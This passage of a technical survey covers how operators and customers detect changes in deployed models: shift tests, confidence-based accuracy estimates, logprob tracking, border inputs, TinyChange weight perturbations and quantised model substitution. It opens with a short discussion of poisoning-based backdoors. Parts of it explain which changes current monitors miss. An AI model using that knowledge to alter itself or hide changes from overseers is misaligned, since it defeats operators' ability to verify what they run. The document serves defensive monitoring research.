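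*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) identifies another limit on the threat. Many attacks plant a backdoor only by adding mislabeled examples to the training data. The training process then has to learn the trigger rule from examples, so a defender with access to the weights and as many labeled examples of triggers as training used can learn it too. The result doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or control the randomness of training, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box version. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger. Obtaining them is often the hard part, and Kaneko treats it as a separate problem.

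All of this concerns a backdoor that is already in the model when the client receives it. Tampering after delivery is easier to catch. An operator who stores a cryptographic hash of the trusted weights can detect a later edit to the file without looking at any outputs. The hash is a short code that changes if any part of the file does. Customers of a language model service can't make this check because they have no access to the file.

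## Experiments that change the data and keep the model fixed

The simplest way to test an output monitor is to train a classifier, keep its weights fixed and change the inputs it receives. The experimenters know the correct labels, so they can compare each alarm with the actual loss of accuracy.

### How many inputs it takes to notice a shift

In *Failing Loudly*, the founding comparison, Rabanser and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 (a standard image network) on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). They then changed the test images in ten ways. Some changes added random noise, some rotated, moved and enlarged the images, one added small perturbations designed to fool the classifier, and one removed images of a single class, which is a pure label shift. Most changes affected 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images. For each change, they ran two-sample tests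 at the 5% significance level on samples of 10 to 10,000 test images.

The table shows how often each method detected a shift, averaged over all the changes.

| What the test compares | 10 images | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probabilities, one test per class | 19% | 47% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Predicted classes only | 3% | 12% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels | 3% | 26% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
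| 32 principal components of the pixels | 11% | 30% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
| 32 numbers from an untrained network | 12% | 27% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| A second classifier trained to tell old images from new | 1% | 11% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The softmax probabilities did best in every column. They detected as many shifts from 50 images as the predicted classes did from 1,000. This makes sense because blurring a photo of a dog can lower the model's confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the predicted class. An operator who stores only the predicted labels discards most of the signal.

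Detection rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the shift. With softmax probabilities and 10,000 images, the tests always detected the strongest noise but detected the weakest only 10% of the time. Removing images of one class was also hard to detect, with a detection rate of 7% for 200 images and 70% for 10,000. This is a label shift, which the theorem behind black box shift detection covers, but the theorem concerns exact frequencies, and samples are noisy. For example, removing a tenth of one class out of ten lowers its share from 10% to 9.1%, which is less than one standard deviation of that share in a sample of 1,000.

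Some of the shifts the tests detected were harmless. The COIL-100 dataset contains photographs of 100 objects taken from all sides. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on views from one half of the rotation and evaluated it on the other half. The tests detected the difference, although the classifier's accuracy did not drop. The tests even detected a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

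To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, the researchers picked out the images that looked least like the old data and checked the classifier's answers on those. This required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the images in the sample. Later work has tried to do without labels entirely.

### Turning confidence into an accuracy estimate

Suppose a classifier gets eight of ten labeled reference inputs right, for an accuracy of 80%. Its confidences on the ten are 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.58, which average 0.85. On a new batch of ten unlabeled inputs, its confidences are 0.98, 0.94, 0.90, 0.86, 0.82, 0.81, 0.64, 0.63, 0.60 and 0.52, which average 0.77. Three common methods give different estimates of its accuracy on the new batch.

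| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | The mean confidence of the new batch | 77% |
| Difference of confidences | Old accuracy minus the fall in mean confidence, 80 − (85 − 77) | 72% |
| Average thresholded confidence | The share of new predictions above a threshold | 60% |

Garg and colleagues introduced average thresholded confidence in 2022. The operator chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of reference predictions below it equals the reference error rate. Here the error rate is 20%, so the threshold falls between the second-lowest confidence, 0.65, and the third-lowest, 0.80. Six of the ten new predictions are above it. The method also works with negative entropy instead of the maximum probability, and that version was usually more accurate in their tests.

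Each method depends on a different assumption. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that average confidence is an unbiased estimate of accuracy if the model is calibrated on the new data. If 90% of the predictions made at 0.9 confidence are right, and the same match holds at every other level, then averaging over the levels gives the accuracy. Difference of confidences works even if the model is miscalibrated, as long as the gap between confidence and accuracy stays the same. Thresholded confidence is accurate if the share of predictions below the old threshold still matches the error rate.

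The two groups of researchers reached opposite conclusions about which method is best. The table gives each estimate's average error in percentage points, after the researchers recalibrated the confidences on reference data. The first four rows come from Garg and colleagues and the last two from Kivimäki and colleagues.

| Test | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Thresholded confidence |
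|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| 17 animal groups, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| 17 animal groups, new subtypes | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
| Synthetic data, straight class boundary | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Synthetic data, curved class boundary | 4.2 | 4.3 | 12.6 |

Garg and colleagues tested neural networks, mostly on large sets of images, where models tend to become overconfident after a shift, so average confidence overstates accuracy. Kivimäki and colleagues tested seven other kinds of classifier, such as logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, on simulated data with two input features. They created shifts by raising the share of hard cases and made each estimate from only 500 predictions, which is closer to what an operator would have. Most of their models stayed fairly well calibrated. Thresholding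 does worse in that situation because it counts a prediction with confidence 0.64, below the threshold, as a certain error, though a calibrated model is right on 64% of such predictions. On the reference data, errors above the threshold offset these correct answers below it, but a new mix of easy and hard cases upsets that balance.

Kivimäki and colleagues suggest that, at a minimum, an accuracy estimate's typical error should be smaller than the change in accuracy it is meant to detect. In the largest shift with a straight boundary, the accuracy of XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, fell by 3.1 points. Average confidence met the standard with an error of 1.1 points, but thresholded confidence was off by 6.2 points and failed.

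Sampling noise limits how precisely confidence can predict a batch's accuracy, even for a perfectly calibrated model. If the model makes 500 predictions, each with 0.9 confidence, the number of correct ones has a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 6.7. The batch's accuracy will usually fall within about 2.6 percentage points of 90%. Kivimäki and colleagues give an exact version of this interval for predictions with different confidences.

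Good calibration on the reference data does not guarantee that average confidence will match accuracy after the data change. In a test with a curved class boundary, logistic regression started out 80% accurate, and recalibration reduced its calibration error to 0.1%. The model could only draw a straight boundary, so its accuracy fell to 52% as hard cases became more common, even though the right answer for any given input had not changed. Average confidence was then wrong by 27 points as an estimate of accuracy. It must have been too high, because a two-class model's confidence can't go below 0.5. The estimate was therefore still close to 79%, and an operator watching it would have seen almost no change.

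Across all simulated models and shifts, the error of average confidence as an estimate of accuracy correlated at 0.98 or higher with the calibration error on the shifted data, when the confidences had been recalibrated. Estimating accuracy this way therefore depends on the model still being calibrated, and checking calibration requires labels, just as measuring accuracy does.

Unbalanced data and linked data cause further problems. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that models trained on unbalanced medical images tend to be overconfident on common classes and underconfident on rare ones. These errors can cancel in an overall average, so a change in the class mix could make an estimate that had looked accurate wrong. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) points out that researchers validated thresholded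 confidence mainly on independent inputs, and calls for new estimators for networks of linked items that account for the links.

### Entropy and accuracy in language models

A language model's answer contains hundreds of tokens, each with its own entropy, so a monitor has to summarize these values to estimate accuracy. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) calculated entropy from the top 20 logprobs at each token and reduced each answer to ten statistics, including the mean, the maximum and several percentiles. They then trained a small classifier on answers already marked right or wrong, and averaged its predictions to estimate accuracy on mathematics and science tests that were not in its training data.

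They tried this on nine open-weight models of 3 to 20 billion parameters. The results depended heavily on which labeled examples they used. When the examples came from one easy test and one very hard one, the average error was between 3 and 15 points, depending on the model. When they came from two tests of medium difficulty, it was 9 to 19 points. A single labeled test was generally not enough, and the typical error was 20 to 27 points across the many versions they tried.

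The simpler threshold method, applied to the highest entropy in each answer, had a median error of 8 points over all the combinations of training tests, compared with 13 for the trained classifier. The classifier has the advantage of also accepting graded scores. The researchers used it to predict how another language model would rate replies in ordinary conversations, but the predictions followed the ratings closely for only four of the nine models.

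Estimates for a whole test could be accurate even when the method was barely better than chance at telling whether individual answers were right, because the errors averaged out. That suits monitoring, which depends on the total. But a 15-point error is too large for most alarms, and these models are far smaller than the leading ones, some of which return no logprobs.

### Ignoring shifts that do no harm

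Another approach checks whether the training data determine the right answer for the new inputs. Many slightly different models could fit the same training data equally well. If they all agree on a new input, the training data probably determine its answer, even if the input looks very unusual. If they disagree, some of them must be wrong. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), which uses this idea.

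D3M works in three steps:

1. Train a classifier whose last layer gives a range of plausible logits for each input (a normal distribution for each logit) instead of a single value. The classifier's official prediction is the class with the highest average probability.
2. Take a batch of held-out reference inputs and draw many sets of logits. Turn each set into probabilities and pick a label at random according to them. For each set of draws, record how often the labels differ from the official predictions, and keep the highest rate. Repeat with many batches to learn what rates are normal.
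3. Do the same with each batch of new inputs, and raise an alarm if the highest rate is above, say, the 90th percentile of the normal ones.

Suppose the batch has 20 inputs and three sets of draws differ from the official predictions on 1, 3 and 2 of them. The highest disagreement rate is 3/20, or 15%. If the 90th percentile for reference batches is 20%, this batch does not trigger an alarm, but a later batch with a highest rate of 30% would.

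Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy: heart disease records from different hospitals, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set called CIFAR-10.1, and tissue slides from hospitals that use different staining and scanners. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm with 10 inputs and with 50. Every method had a target false-alarm rate of 10%.

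| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box shift detection | 13%, 46% | 7%, 12% | 16%, 87% |
| Ensemble of networks | 13%, 64% | 33%, 68% | 14%, 82% |
| Detectron | 24%, 82% | 37%, 83% | 97%, 96% |
| D3M | 38%, 69% | 40%, 74% | 89%, 99% |

On CIFAR-10.1, black box shift detection flagged the shift no more often than its false-alarm rate. D3M did much better on all three datasets, and about as well as Detectron, an earlier method that also looks for disagreement. Unlike Detectron, D3M does not require keeping the training data or training new models during monitoring. It also raised no alarm during a harmless shift in hospital records that set off several other monitors.

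Its detection rate varied widely between runs, though, with a standard deviation of 33 points on the heart disease data with 50 inputs. The researchers also reported only runs that met the false-alarm target, and an operator would need reference data and some tuning to find a setting that meets it.

Like a confidence monitor, D3M partly measures ordinary low confidence. Because the sampled models differ only in their last layer, they mostly agree with each other, so Nguyen and colleagues pick labels at random to increase the disagreement. A label picked this way differs from the top one more often when the top probability is low. D3M could therefore miss inputs on which the model is confidently wrong. Its theoretical guarantees assume that the right answer for an input has not changed. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the method does not yet work for language models that classify by following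 a prompt, because these lack the special last layer.

### When confidence stays high as accuracy falls

All of these methods work only if the output probabilities change when accuracy does. New varieties of a familiar class are a hard case. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained image classifiers on 25 broad categories, such as dogs and fungi, and tested them on breeds and species missing from the training data. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, fell from 91% to 61%, but its average confidence fell only from 93% to 82%.

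A monitor would easily detect this 11-point fall in average confidence from a couple of hundred inputs on each side of the comparison, but it would underestimate the drop in accuracy. Average confidence gives an estimate of 82% for the new accuracy, and difference of confidences gives about 80%, but the true accuracy is 61%.

The pattern was similar for all five network designs in the study. On most datasets, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points, while confidence fell by 7 to 16. On a dataset of plants and animals with thousands of species in training, accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points and confidence by 2 to 4. Results were better for categories with many varieties in the training data. For example, the classifier was trained on 117 kinds of dog and stayed well calibrated on new ones.

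Su and colleagues then compared new subtypes with noise, blur and other image damage that lowered accuracy by the same amount. Averaged over four datasets, damaged images lowered ResNet-50's confidence by 17 points and new subtypes lowered it by 10. Using artificially damaged images to learn how much accuracy a given fall in confidence represents would therefore underestimate the loss from new subtypes. On the 25-category dataset, assuming confidence and accuracy fall roughly in proportion, this method would estimate a loss of about 18 points of accuracy, when the actual loss was 30.

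Recalibrating on familiar subtypes helped only a little, reducing ResNet-50's calibration error on the new ones from 22 points to 18. Flagging individual low-confidence images didn't help much either. A threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images caught only 12–16% of images from new subtypes on the three larger image datasets where accuracy fell most, and 6% on the plants and animals. Pretraining on a broader set of images narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy but did not close it.

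A model can also stay confident when its input images are visibly damaged. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial photographs with artificial cloud, sensor noise and blur. Each model had fixed weights and a small classifier trained on top. At the middle level of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. Average confidence, inferred from their calibration figures, fell much less, from about 87% to roughly 70%. Under the heaviest cloud, accuracy was 15%, and discarding the least confident tenth of the predictions no longer made the rest more accurate.

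One of the models, TerraMind, may have become more confident as its accuracy fell. Under the heaviest noise, its calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.90. If nearly all of that gap was overconfidence, as it was for almost every model in the study, its average confidence was at least about 0.90 and its accuracy at most about 10%. On clean images, the model was 87% accurate with a calibration error of 0.03, so its average confidence was no higher than 0.90. An alarm triggered by falling confidence would probably not have gone off.

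The models pretrained on satellite and aerial images were more overconfident than those pretrained on everyday photographs. Lehmann and colleagues found that the first group's internal representations also changed less when the images were damaged, and they hypothesize that this made the classifier's confidence fall less. But the two groups also differed in size and design, and one of the satellite models had stable representations without being especially overconfident.

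### The same estimates with altered weights

The accuracy estimates can also fail when the inputs haven't shifted, if someone has altered the weights. Changing the last layer to multiply every logit by 1.5, as in the earlier three-class example, would raise confidence without changing any answers. The accuracy estimates from average confidence and difference of confidences would both rise, as would the estimate from thresholded confidence once more predictions passed the old threshold.

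The detection rates don't apply to changes in the model either. Noise in an image and errors in the weights might reduce accuracy by the same amount but affect confidence quite differently, as image damage and new subtypes did in Su and colleagues' experiments. These experiments also don't test how well fixed probes work, because a shift in the inputs does not affect the probes.

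## Experiments that change the weights by measured amounts

Experimenters test fixed probes by keeping the input the same and changing the model. Chauvin and colleagues, who developed logprob tracking, built the TinyChange benchmark for this purpose. It alters a language model by graded amounts, so experimenters can find the smallest change that each method detects.

### Fifty-eight versions of the same model

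TinyChange produces 58 variants of a model in four ways, doubling the strength from each level to the next.

| Kind of change | What it does | Weakest | Strongest | Variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Trains all the weights on new examples | 1 step | 512 steps | 10 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) | Trains a small addition to some of the layers | 1 step | 512 steps | 10 |
| Random noise | Adds a normally distributed random number to every weight | Standard deviation 0.00003 | Standard deviation 1 | 16 |
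| Pruning | Sets weights to zero, choosing the smallest or choosing at random | 0.1% of weights | All weights | 22 |

Chauvin and colleagues applied these changes to five open-weight models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, producing 290 variants. The fine-tuning examples were real users' conversations with GPT-4, one per training step. Models like these already write similar text, so training on it should change them only slightly. The researchers wanted slight changes because they expect most updates to real services to be subtle.

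They also imitated the nondeterminism of a busy server by running their probes in the same batches as unrelated prompts. A real service may also send successive requests to different GPUs, so its outputs could be noisier than those in the laboratory.

### Logprob tracking, step by step

The method compares two sets of responses to one short prompt:

1. Send the letter "x" ten times in each period, and request one token of output with the logprobs of the top candidates.
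2. List every token that appears in any response. If a token is missing from one response, fill in the lowest logprob which that response does contain, since the true value can't be higher.
3. Average each token's logprob within each period.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all the tokens. This gives the statistic S.
5. Shuffle the responses between the two periods many times and recalculate S. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the observed value.

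For m tokens, the statistic is

S = (1/m) × Σᵢ |mean logprob of token i before − mean logprob of token i after|

Suppose an observer collects three responses per period, with two tokens in each. Token A has logprobs of −0.50, −0.51 and −0.52 before and −0.54, −0.55 and −0.56 after, so its average falls by 0.04. Token B has −1.20, −1.21 and −1.22 before and −1.13, −1.14 and −1.15 after, so its average rises by 0.07. This makes S 0.055. There are 20 ways to split six responses into two groups of three, and only the real split and the same split with the periods swapped give a value this large, so the p-value is 2/20, or 10%. Neither token's logprobs overlap between the periods, but three responses per period are too few to rule out chance. With ten per period, there are 184,756 possible splits, and the same lack of overlap would give a p-value of about 0.00001.

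Because S uses absolute differences, a rise in one token's logprob can't cancel a fall in another's. For the same reason, S is above zero even when nothing has changed, so the observer needs the shuffles.

The choice of prompt made little difference. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts of up to 33 tokens, and the longest prompt's AUC was only about one percentage point higher than that of the single-letter prompt.

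### Comparing sampled text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a two-sample test for customers who see only text. In the main setup, the customer has the model continue 25 short Wikipedia passages, ten times each at temperature 1, and keeps the first 50 tokens of each continuation. The test then checks whether continuations from the two periods are as similar to each other as continuations from the same period.

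Its measure of resemblance counts the positions at which two continuations have the same token. For each prompt, the distance between the periods is

distance = average match within the old period + average match within the new period − 2 × average match between periods

Suppose the original model continues a prompt with "a red car" or "a red bus", equally often, and the changed model with "a blue car" or "a blue bus", equally often. Two continuations from the same period match in 2.5 of the three word positions on average, and two from different periods match in 1.5. The distance is 2.5 + 2.5 − 2 × 1.5 = 2. If the model had not changed, all three averages would be equal and the distance would be zero. Statisticians call this kind of distance a maximum mean discrepancy.

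Counting matches is more practical than looking for identical continuations, because long texts almost never repeat exactly. However, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss changes in how words are combined. If a model switches from "a red car" and "a blue bus" to "a red bus" and "a blue car", each word is as common in its position as before, so the distance is zero.

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across models with quantised weights or watermarked text. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples. After a single pass through the examples (42 training steps), the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Fine-tuning on one subject evidently affects outputs on others, which helps explain why an arbitrary probe like "x" can work.

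### How small a change each method detects

Chauvin and colleagues compared logprob tracking with model equality testing and with a small knowledge test of 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra from MMLU, a standard benchmark. This test compares accuracy on each question separately, so a gain on one can't hide a loss on another.

For each method, they compared the original model with itself 1,000 times and with each variant 1,000 times, using ten responses per prompt on each side. The last column of the table gives the smallest share of weights pruned at which the average AUC was still at least 0.9.

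| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost | Smallest detectable pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 | 0.1% or less |
| Knowledge test | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 | 6.25% |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 | 50% |

The intervals for logprob tracking and the knowledge test overlap, so the difference in overall AUC could be due to chance. The knowledge test costs more than 2,000 times as much, which is too large a difference to be due to chance. Logprob tracking reliably detected even the lowest level of pruning in the benchmark, so its detection limit may be lower.

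These AUCs are averages over changes ranging from a single training step to the removal of all the model's weights. They are useful for ranking the methods, but 0.915 is not the chance of catching a particular change. At the GPT-4.1 prices in the study, the costs correspond to sending each prompt once an hour, so an observer would need ten hours to collect ten new responses to it.

### Border inputs in the laboratory

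Border inputs are prompts whose top tokens are nearly tied, and theory predicts that they are extremely sensitive to model changes at low temperature. Using them also requires only the model's text output. Chauvin and colleagues tested them on an extended version of TinyChange with nine models and weaker changes than the original, down to pruning one weight in a million.

Border inputs at temperature 0 were easy to find. Each model had between 105 and 1,182 among 20,000 very short candidate prompts. Each test used five of these prompts and measured the total variation distance between 50 reference replies per prompt and three new replies collected later, averaged over the prompts.

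Suppose the original model is equally likely to answer each prompt with either of two tokens. If a weight change makes it always choose one of them, the distance is 0.5 for every prompt. An unchanged model can produce the same distance on one prompt by chance, but the probability of this on all five prompts is about 0.1%. In the experiments, five prompts with ten replies each did better than one prompt with 50.

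With three replies per prompt, the border-input method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. Model equality testing, rerun at temperature 0 to make the comparison fair, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. After one step of full fine-tuning, border inputs still had an AUC of 0.87. Logprob tracking remained slightly better overall.

The $2.20 covers a complete test of 15 requests every hour, while the earlier $0.14 covers a single request, so the two methods cost about the same per request.

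### What entropy and maximum probability leave out

These AUCs do not apply to a monitor that records only entropy or maximum probability. Logprob tracking compares each token's logprob with its earlier value, but a single-number summary does not record which token had which probability, so opposite changes can cancel out.

For example, a model that answers "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "No" with 0.4 might switch to 0.4 and 0.6. Its entropy and maximum probability would not change, but both logprobs would move by 0.41, so S would be 0.41.

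Smaller changes can also be hard to see in entropy and maximum probability. In the earlier three-class example, raising the second logit by 0.1 and lowering the third by 0.1 barely affected entropy and lowered the maximum probability by only 0.011. But the three logprobs changed by −0.017, +0.083 and −0.117, which gives an S of 0.072. Each statistic has its own noise, so these figures don't translate directly into detection rates.

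Summaries do have the advantage of showing whether the model has become more or less confident, which S doesn't show. An operator who stores the individual logprobs can calculate both S and the summaries.

### Why low-rank updates are hard to detect

Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) was hard for all three methods to detect in the original TinyChange tests. LoRA keeps the original weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, which it trains. In TinyChange, this product had rank 8 and was added only in the attention layers. Chauvin and colleagues measured how far each kind of training moved the weights of the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B.

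| Training steps | Distance, LoRA | Distance, full fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3,000 |
| 16 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,400 |
| 256 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 250 |

LoRA took 256 steps to move the weights about as far as one step of full fine-tuning. A detector that compares the two methods after the same number of steps is therefore comparing very different amounts of change.

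Rank alone could shrink the update by a factor of at most 11, so it can't account for the 3,000-fold gap that Chauvin and colleagues attribute to it. A low-rank approximation of the full update is smaller because it keeps only the largest few singular values (the strengths of the independent directions in which a matrix acts). But the matrices in this model have at most 896 singular values, so the squares of the eight largest make up at least 8/896 of the sum of all the squares. The best rank-8 approximation therefore has at least 9%, or about 1/11, of the full update's length.

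Other features of LoRA probably matter more. It left most layers unchanged, and one of its two thin matrices normally starts at zero, so their product is tiny for the first few training steps.

Rounding may also contribute. TinyChange stored weights in bfloat16, a format with two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighboring values are about 0.00012 apart, so the computer rounds away any change smaller than about 0.00006. Common optimizers move each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, and the learning rate here was 0.000001. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) observed this effect in *RL's Razor*, where many weights appeared not to change during reinforcement learning. When they repeated the training with a more precise format, the weights did change, and the models performed identically.

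Longer training changes more weights despite the rounding. In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a full fine-tune left only 6–7% of the weights in the listed middle and outer layers unchanged, compared with 81% of the embedding weights, which represent the input tokens. The weights moved a total distance of 6.34, less than half a percent of the length of the weight vector.

### How far weight distance predicts output drift

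Chauvin and colleagues treat weight distance as a proxy for how hard a change is to detect. This works reasonably well for comparing changes of one kind, such as more or fewer steps of the same fine-tuning. It can fail badly for comparing different kinds, because the effect on the logits depends on the direction of the change as well as its length. In an extreme case, swapping two hidden units along with all their connections would change many weights but leave the outputs identical apart from rounding.

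Training produces less extreme versions of the same effect. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) studied published checkpoints from throughout the training of the Pythia models. They measured output drift with the KL divergence, which is the original model's log probability for an output minus the changed model's, averaged over outputs drawn from the original. They estimated it by comparing the probabilities that each checkpoint gave to 10,000 texts.

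Late in training, the squared distance between weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the KL divergence between outputs grew as about the 0.2 power of the number of steps. Ten times as many steps therefore meant about ten times the squared weight distance but only about 1.6 times the KL divergence. The KL exponent rose with model size, from 0.15 for the smallest model to 0.33 for the largest, which had 6.9 billion parameters.

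Kishino and colleagues also compared versions of a 410-million-parameter model trained from different random starting weights. The versions' outputs differed by about 0.1 bits per byte of text. Across 66 other pairs, each a base model and its fine-tuned version, the median difference was 0.40 bits per byte. Models trained entirely separately can thus behave more alike than a model and its fine-tuned version.

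*Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) found that a given weight change usually altered a network's softmax outputs more early in training than later. For most of training, larger weight changes between one pass through the data and the next were associated with smaller output changes.

These results come from training, which favors weight changes that preserve good outputs. Memory faults and random noise aren't filtered this way, so weight changes of the same size could do more damage. Because the size of a weight change doesn't determine how much the outputs change, operators should measure the outputs directly.

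### Whether larger drift means lower accuracy

Output drift predicts lost accuracy better than weight distance does, though how much better depends on the experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and items of clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even ones. They tried many training settings and recorded how much accuracy the network lost on clothing.

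| Measure of change | Share of variation in lost accuracy it explains (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.96 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Straight-line (L2) distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Weight distance, by three measures | 0.34–0.58 |

How output drift is measured matters, since straight-line distance did no better than some of the weight measures. In language models with 3 billion parameters, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation.

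*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much weaker relationship. Across its models, tasks and training methods, the correlation between KL divergence and lost accuracy was 0.52 (R² = 0.27). One version of Qwen 2.5 1.5B trained on instruction following had a divergence of 25.0 and lost 3.0 points on other tasks, while another trained on general-knowledge questions had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points.

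Both groups found that reinforcement learning moved the outputs less than supervised fine-tuning and caused less forgetting. They disagree about how precisely the size of the drift predicts the amount of forgetting. Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, so some of the scatter in their results may be measurement error.

Both groups measured drift on inputs from the task they had trained the model on. An outside observer usually doesn't know what an unannounced update was for, and drift on the letter "x" may be much less informative than drift on task inputs.

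Gao and colleagues' text-based distance has a similar limitation. When they compared different versions of the same models on programming problems, the distance explained 39% of the variation in the accuracy gaps. Some pairs had very different outputs but similar accuracy, often because both versions failed in different ways, such as one writing incorrect code and the other writing nonsense.

### Which way entropy moves

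In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured entropy directly while training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. With standard settings, entropy fell steeply. It also fell on prompts unrelated to the training, though by less, so even a badly chosen set of probe prompts might have shown some of the decline.

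The training method limits how much one update can raise a token's probability, normally to 1.2 times its previous value. This hardly restricts a token with a probability of 0.9, but a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. When Jin and colleagues raised the limit to 1.28, unlikely tokens had more room to grow, and entropy rose during training instead of falling. This fits the formula from the theory, in which favoring improbable options increases entropy. Doing more updates on the same batch of answers strengthened the existing trend, whether entropy was rising or falling.

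*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) also describes both entropy collapse and "entropy explosion" as risks of reinforcement learning, and warns that methods for preventing collapse can cause explosion. More generally, *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) says that entropy usually falls when a model is trained to convergence.

Noise and pruning don't necessarily move entropy in a fixed direction either. Removing all the weights maximizes entropy by making every logit equal, but removing a few could raise or lower it. For noise, the direction can depend on how confident the model was to begin with. Suppose noise moves the gap between two options' logits up or down by 0.5 with equal probability. If the options were tied, average entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.663 nats, since a tie already has the highest possible entropy. If the top option had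 a probability of 0.99, average entropy rises from 0.056 to 0.060 nats. Noise in the weights could also shift the logits systematically, which would alter both results.

Even a clear fall in entropy doesn't show whether a model has improved. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that performance rises as entropy falls during reinforcement learning, and cites an empirical formula for it:

performance = b − a × exp(entropy)

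where a and b are constants fitted to the training run. Jin and colleagues found that this isn't a necessary trade. When they added a term that kept entropy near its starting level, accuracy on a hard mathematics test continued to improve and ended higher than without the term.

The relationship between entropy and test scores also varied by task. During training on mathematics alone, lower entropy went with higher scores on a programming test (a rank correlation of −0.89) but with lower scores on following instructions (0.63). Four of the five mathematics tests showed little correlation (between −0.15 and 0.09). An operator who saw entropy fall could have concluded that the model was getting better or worse, depending on the test.

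Confidence became less informative at the same time. Before training, the model generally gave higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. Standard training raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap between them.

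## Experiments with quantised, substituted and tampered models

Few providers would deliberately add random noise to a model they sell. A far more likely change is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The simplest method chooses a step size for a group of weights and rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of it. With b bits, the step is

s = (largest absolute weight in the group) / (2^(b−1) − 1)

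If the largest weight is 0.635, the step is 0.005 at 8 bits and 0.091 at 4 bits. A weight of 0.1234 then becomes 0.125 at 8 bits and 0.091 at 4 bits.

Providers quantise models mainly to save money. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB at 16 bits per weight but 35 GB at 4 bits, so the smaller version needs fewer GPUs and often runs faster. Many publishers openly offer quantised versions. It is a problem when a provider advertises the original but serves something cheaper, which Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) call model substitution in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. They point out that this can also happen without intent to deceive, for example when a busy service reroutes requests to another version.

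Benchmark scores often give little sign that a model has been quantised. In Cai and colleagues' tests, 8-bit quantisation lowered Llama 3 70B's score on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU from 78.2% to 77.8% and left Gemma 2 9B's at 71.9%. The largest drop was for Llama 3 8B on a mathematics test, from 20.4% to 15.2%. But the reported spread of the quantised model's score over repeated runs was exactly zero, which suggests that the runs were not independent.

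### Telling models apart by their text

Cai and colleagues also tried to identify quantised models from their replies. They made two 8-bit versions of each of four open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. For every version, they collected 10,000 replies to train a text classifier and 1,000 to test it. The classifier classified each reply as coming from the original or the quantised model.

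The classifier did no better than guessing, with accuracy between 48.7% and 51.7% for every model, both kinds of quantisation and all four text encoders. The same approach had earlier distinguished models from different families with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in the same family with about 80%. Quantisation evidently changes the text much less than switching models does.

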